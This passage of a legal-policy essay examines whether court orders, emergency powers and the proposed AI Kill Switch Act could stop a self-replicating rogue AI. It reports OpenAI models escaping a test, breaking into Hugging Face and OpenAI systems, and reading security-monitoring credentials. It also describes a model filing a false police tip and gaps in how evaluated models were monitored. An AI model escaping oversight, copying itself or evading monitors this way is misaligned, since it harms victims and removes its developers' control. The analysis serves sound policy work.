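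Senators from both parties tried to change this in the International Cybercrime Prevention Act, which they reintroduced in June 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service, its main provision on botnets would have let courts issue injunctions against actual or imminent violations of section 1030(a)(5) that damaged at least 100 computers in a year. Installing or keeping control of malicious software could count as damage. Another bill from the same Congress, the CCP Trade Secrets Act, had largely similar provisions. Neither became law, and no direct successor seems to have followed.

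The threshold would have covered the hundreds of Exchange web shells but not the eight American computers in the Snake warrant. For a rogue AI, it would have excluded case A, where the machines are rented, and it might have excluded a network in its early days, when stopping it would be easiest. The bill would also have kept the link to section 1030(a)(5), so it would still have required a human offender.

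Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an AI company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The order would not require a judge's approval or a crime, only the secretary's finding that a "covered incident" had happened. Covered incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, obtaining its own weights without permission, and pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend.

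This would remove the problem of the missing offender, but only for large companies. The bill covers models whose computing power cost more than $100 million, and companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Such a company could be ordered to stop the copies it runs itself, but it could not stop those on hacked servers. The bill would probably not cover the smaller open-weight models in the self-copying tests.

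The bill also makes an exception for incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test but happened outside the controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception did not apply. OpenAI could reply that the models were still doing the test. The bill's sponsor cites this incident as the reason to pass it, so it would be odd if the bill did not cover it, and Congress could easily fix the wording. The bill was still pending on 6 August, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

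### Who would oppose an order

Nobody opposed the 2018 and 2021 orders in court before the judges signed them. Probably nobody would oppose an order against copies of a rogue AI on hacked servers either, since the servers' owners would not want them there. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have good reason to help the FBI.

An AI company is more likely to fight when an order stops its product. In March 2026 a federal court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then threw the order out in August. EFF, a digital-rights group, filed a brief against Amazon's broad reading of the law, as did the Knight First Amendment Institute, joined by the ACLU (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*). Perplexity had a hearing before the order was issued because Amazon had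 brought a civil lawsuit. With a warrant, the company could have gone to court only afterwards.

Cloud customers might object too. A business whose account was shut down by mistake could lose a lot of money, and would want a judge to hear its side quickly. Even a customer whose agent had broken into other systems might say that the agent was following instructions, or that the fault was now fixed.

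Companies might also dispute whether a model had gone rogue. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, rejects that description of the Hugging Face break-in and attributes it to self-serving hype. In a one-sided hearing, the judge would hear only the government's account of what the model had done. The Kill Switch Act would give the company a chance to respond, but only after the order took effect. The company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, and the request would fail if no answer came within five days. It could also appeal to a federal court in Washington within 60 days. The request to the secretary would not suspend the order, and a company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

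## Whether a court order could arrive in time

The FBI had months to gather evidence against VPNFilter, and the government could let owners clean most of the Exchange servers before it asked for a warrant. A rogue AI that copies itself might allow neither. Whether an order would come in time depends on the length of five stages:

- Detection lasts until somebody notices the attack.
- Investigation lasts until the government knows enough to ask for an order.
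- Authorization lasts until a judge signs.
- Execution lasts until a company or the FBI carries out the order.
- Spread lasts until the change reaches every infected machine.

| Stage | VPNFilter | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 to 20 months, depending on when in 2016 the botnet started | 3 days |
| Investigation | 200 days | 12 weeks |
| Authorization | 74 days at most | 9 days at most |
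| Execution | 1 day | 4 days at most |
| Spread | About two months to the peak number of routers, years for the rest | None, because each deletion worked at once |

For VPNFilter, detection was probably the longest stage before the order, and the change then took even longer to reach the last routers. For Exchange, the investigation took longest, though much of that time was spent waiting for Microsoft's fix and for owners to act.

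### How fast AI-run intrusions move

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, at times making several requests a second, and people stepped in at only a handful of points in each attack.

On 10 May 2026, an attacker went from break-in to stolen database in under an hour. The security company Sysdig recorded the intrusion and thought an AI agent had run everything after the break-in, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. The attacker got in through a flaw in Marimo, a program for writing and running code in a browser. The attacker then took two sets of cloud login details from the machine, used them through 11 internet addresses, and obtained a key to another server.

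The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models lasted longer. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates it from 9 to 13 July and counts 17,600 actions, or two or three a minute. Most of them failed. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models still ran their own code on 41 of the company's main servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

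No court could have stopped the theft in May. A warrant on the second day of the Hugging Face attack might have helped, but nobody had noticed the attack by then. A court order could more realistically stop an AI from spreading to new machines than stop a theft, because spreading is slower. Each new copy in the Palisade chain of four machines took about 54 minutes, but the researchers had chosen the targets. Zhou and Freeman expected a replicator's copies on household devices to double only every few days.

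### Who would notice first

OpenAI had several chances to catch its models before July. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the models had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. Around the same time, Sabin wrote, an internal team saw AI agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue, and the attack on Hugging Face began twelve days later.

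On the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI's employees first saw signs that an agent had escaped. On the 19th, AI agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own systems. They read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's security monitoring. An AI with those details might be able to hide from the people watching it.

The delay was partly because OpenAI did not watch these models as closely as others. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an employee says the company carefully monitors agents on its coding platform but runs models under evaluation on a separate system, which it does not monitor by default.

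Hugging Face did better, reporting in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an AI system for sorting security alerts had found the break-in earlier that week. But the attack had continued through a weekend, and the company then changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests it could have responded sooner.

A smaller incident went unreported for much longer. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported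 that the police had not known about the tip because the site had marked it as spam. A false tip is far less conspicuous than a model copying itself onto other people's servers, so the 81 days are a poor estimate of how long an escape would go unnoticed. They show, however, that a developer can take months to discover and report what its model did on somebody else's website.

Developers often have no legal duty to report an incident. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents but, according to Booth, only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An AI quietly copying itself from server to server might fall below both thresholds. Even where the duty applies, California normally gives companies 15 days to report and New York gives them 72 hours.

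A rogue AI might be detected sooner than a web shell, because a copy of a capable model keeps expensive chips busy while a web shell uses almost no computing power. The owner of a hacked AI server might notice within hours that it had slowed down, though a household with an infected TV box probably would not.

### Gathering the evidence

AI can shorten the next stage, analyzing an attack. AI agents helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, which refused to process so many real attack commands, and then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. The same advice would apply to the FBI, which needed two outside experts to work out how VPNFilter chose its servers.

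Faster analysis did not reveal whose model had attacked Hugging Face. The AI worked from many short-lived machines and moved its control channel from one public service to another, so a list of addresses from Friday might have been useless by Monday. OpenAI had the records that could identify the model. On the first day, a cooperative developer could give the FBI most of what an affidavit needs, including the model's instructions and a list of the first machines it contacted. If the developer refused, prosecutors would need a subpoena or a warrant, and the company might challenge a subpoena in court.

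Waiting to collect more evidence is also riskier with a rogue AI than it was with VPNFilter. If the AI's copies double every day, each extra day of watching doubles the number of servers somebody has to clean.

### Quicker procedures and their limits

Under Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, an agent can apply to a magistrate judge for a warrant by telephone or "other reliable electronic means". The judge puts the agent under oath, reads the e-mailed papers or listens to the agent, and sends back a signed warrant. According to the Congressional Research Service, sworn testimony can replace the written affidavit if that is reasonable in the circumstances. Forfeiture warrants for domains should qualify too, since the government requests them in the same manner as search warrants.

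A judge can approve a warrant very quickly. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a Supreme Court case about blood tests for drunk drivers, Chief Justice John Roberts cited judges in a Kansas county who had e-mailed signed warrants back in less than 15 minutes. Some judges in Utah had taken as little as five. But a judge who sees blood-test applications every week can read one in a minute, while the VPNFilter affidavit had fourteen pages about unfamiliar software. An hour or two is a fairer guess for a rogue AI, and even an application made by telephone must include facts that show probable cause.

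In some emergencies, the government can start recording who contacts a server before it gets a court order. Section 3125 of title 18 gives this power to officers designated by a senior Justice Department official. One of the four emergencies it lists is an ongoing attack on a protected computer, if the attack is a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The recording must stop if a judge does not approve it within 48 hours. The power covers only addresses, so the FBI could not use it to redirect a domain or delete a file. It is also uncertain whether an attack would count as a crime if no person was behind it.

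The Fourth Amendment has its own emergency exception, which courts call exigent circumstances. Police may, for example, enter a building without a warrant to save someone from serious injury or to stop a suspect from destroying evidence. An FBI agent could argue that an AI about to shut down a hospital's computers is an emergency of the same kind. None of the published botnet clean-ups relied on this argument, and a court would judge it only after the agents had acted. The exception covers fewer cases as warrants get faster, because the Supreme Court held in *McNeely* that officers who can reasonably get a warrant in time must do so. It lets agents act themselves but does not require VeriSign or a cloud company to do anything.

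Section 2702 of title 18 also lets a cloud company choose to give the government a customer's records, and even the contents of files, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it. An AI attacking a power grid would probably create such an emergency, but one that was only stealing computing time would not. The company may also choose to disclose whatever is needed to protect its own property, which might apply if a customer's AI were attacking the company.

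### After the judge signs

A seized domain does not change everywhere at once, because internet providers' address-lookup servers usually save answers for a while to avoid asking again. VeriSign's records for .com names, which list the source for each name's address, can be saved for two days. A server that saved a record just before a seizure could therefore keep consulting the old source for two days, and that source could keep giving the hackers' address.

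The delay probably mattered little for VPNFilter. Routers asked for toknowall.com only after Photobucket had failed, so few lookup servers would have had a recent answer saved. But copies of a rogue AI that checked their domain every hour would keep the old answer saved on lookup servers. The FBI could shorten the wait by asking the largest lookup services to delete the saved answer, which Google and Cloudflare let anyone request for their public services, but it could not reach every small provider.

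### Companies can act without a judge

A company doesn't need a warrant to close a customer's account or clean its own machines. Hugging Face removed the intruder on its own by cancelling the stolen login details and rebuilding the affected servers. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, and each ban cut the attackers off from the model.

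A company can also get a court order by suing. In October 2020 Microsoft got one against Trickbot, a botnet that criminals used to deliver ransomware, with a complaint based on hacking law, intellectual property and other civil claims. Microsoft announced the order on 12 October. It said that by 18 October it and its partners had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it had first identified. The operators had tried to bring 59 replacements online, and Microsoft had disabled all but one. This is encouraging because a private company kept pace with an opponent who was rebuilding. But Microsoft had studied Trickbot for months beforehand, and an AI might set up replacements faster than people can.

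The government can sometimes order a company to act without going to court, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, noted that the models had been out for three days. Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Moon (2026) reported the suspension in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published seven hours after the letter arrived, so Anthropic took at most seven hours to comply. An order can therefore work within hours on a company that runs the model itself, though it would not reach copies elsewhere.

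The June order also shows the harm that haste can do. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it thought the examples it had seen were minor. A judge would at least have asked for the government's evidence. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the company switched off both models for everybody because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. The government took nearly three weeks to lift the order. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic".

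### Case B, hour by hour

In case B the copies run on hacked American servers and all report to one fixed .com domain. The timeline below assumes that the number of copies doubles every day, that the copies check the domain often, and that a victim takes four days to notice, about as long as the Hugging Face attack lasted. It also assumes that the FBI needs a day to confirm what the domain does and write an affidavit, which would be quick for a botnet case.

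| Hour | Event | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first copy starts on a hacked server | 1 |
| 96 | A victim notices | 16 |
| 100 | The victim finds the domain in its logs and calls the FBI | 18 |
| 124 | Agents have examined a second server, and the affidavit is ready | 36 |
| 126 | A judge hears the agent by telephone and signs | 38 |
| 130 | VeriSign redirects the domain | 43 |
| 178 | The last saved address records expire | 171 |

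The judge took 2 of the 178 hours. Signing instantly would have reduced the final number of copies from 171 to about 161, while the victim noticing a day earlier would have reduced it to about 85.

These figures depend heavily on how fast the copies multiply. If they doubled every three days, only five or six would exist at hour 178, and agents could telephone the owners. If they doubled every 12 hours, there would be about 29,000. The AI would probably run out of servers with suitable chips before then, but the FBI could not clean thousands of servers with the methods it used on Exchange.

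At hour 178 the FBI would have a nearly complete list of infected servers, but the copies would still be running. New copies would also report to the FBI's server, so the list would stay up to date. But if the copies kept doubling every day, agents and owners would have to remove more than half of them daily to make the number fall. The Exchange operation dealt with hundreds of servers in four days or less, so removing 171 copies fast enough looks possible, provided one command works on all of them.

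The emergency recording power could save more time than a faster ruling from a judge. If the domain pointed to a machine at an American hosting company, an officer could ask the company at hour 100 to start recording which addresses contacted it. Most of the 18 infected servers would appear in those records within hours, without a seizure that might warn the AI. The law protects companies from lawsuits for helping with such requests. Agents could then contact the servers' owners or get a search warrant for a short list of servers, and seize the domain last.

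### Orders prepared or approved in advance

The government could do much of the work before an emergency. Prosecutors could draft affidavits and orders with blanks for the domain and the facts, test commands that stop common programs for running models, and agree with VeriSign and the large cloud companies on whom to call at night. The FBI could choose independent experts and investigation tools. Prosecutors already do some of this for botnet warrants, reusing whole paragraphs from earlier cases.

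In the timeline for case B, good preparation might cut the FBI's day of work to a few hours. If it saved 20 hours, the final number of copies would fall from 171 to about 96. An agreement to clear saved address records quickly could save up to two more days. Neither step would require a new law or weaken the judge's role. The main danger is that a form designed for speed would reduce the judge's review to checking boxes, which would worsen the problem Edgar describes, that magistrates get no technical advice.

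Approval in advance would mean that a judge signs an order that takes effect only if certain events happen, such as a model copying itself to machines outside its developer's control. US law allows warrants that depend on a future event, and police use them when they know that a package of drugs is on its way to a house. But the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Grubbs* (2006) that there must already be probable cause to believe the event will occur. No agent could swear to that about an AI that has not escaped, or say which servers it would hack.

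The fourteen-day limit on warrants is another obstacle. The FBI got around it in the PlugX case by renewing its warrants, but it knew about the infected computers when it asked for the first one. Congress would have to create a new kind of order, a standing warrant against future AI systems, which would resemble a general warrant because it would name neither the machines nor their owners.

A standing order to a developer is easier to defend, because it could name one company and one model and require the company to keep a tested way to shut the model down. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give a cabinet secretary a similar power without a judge's approval. If a court approved the conditions beforehand, the company could contest them without the time pressure of an emergency, and the court would already have settled what evidence the government needs. The conditions would have to be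 public, or at least known to the company. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, criticises the administration's existing framework for advanced models on this ground. As of October it was still unpublished, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The trigger would be hard to write. A broad one could shut down a useful product over a test that went slightly wrong, and a narrow one might miss a novel kind of escape. The company would also have to notice that the trigger had occurred, and in July OpenAI noticed only after the victim had made the incident public.
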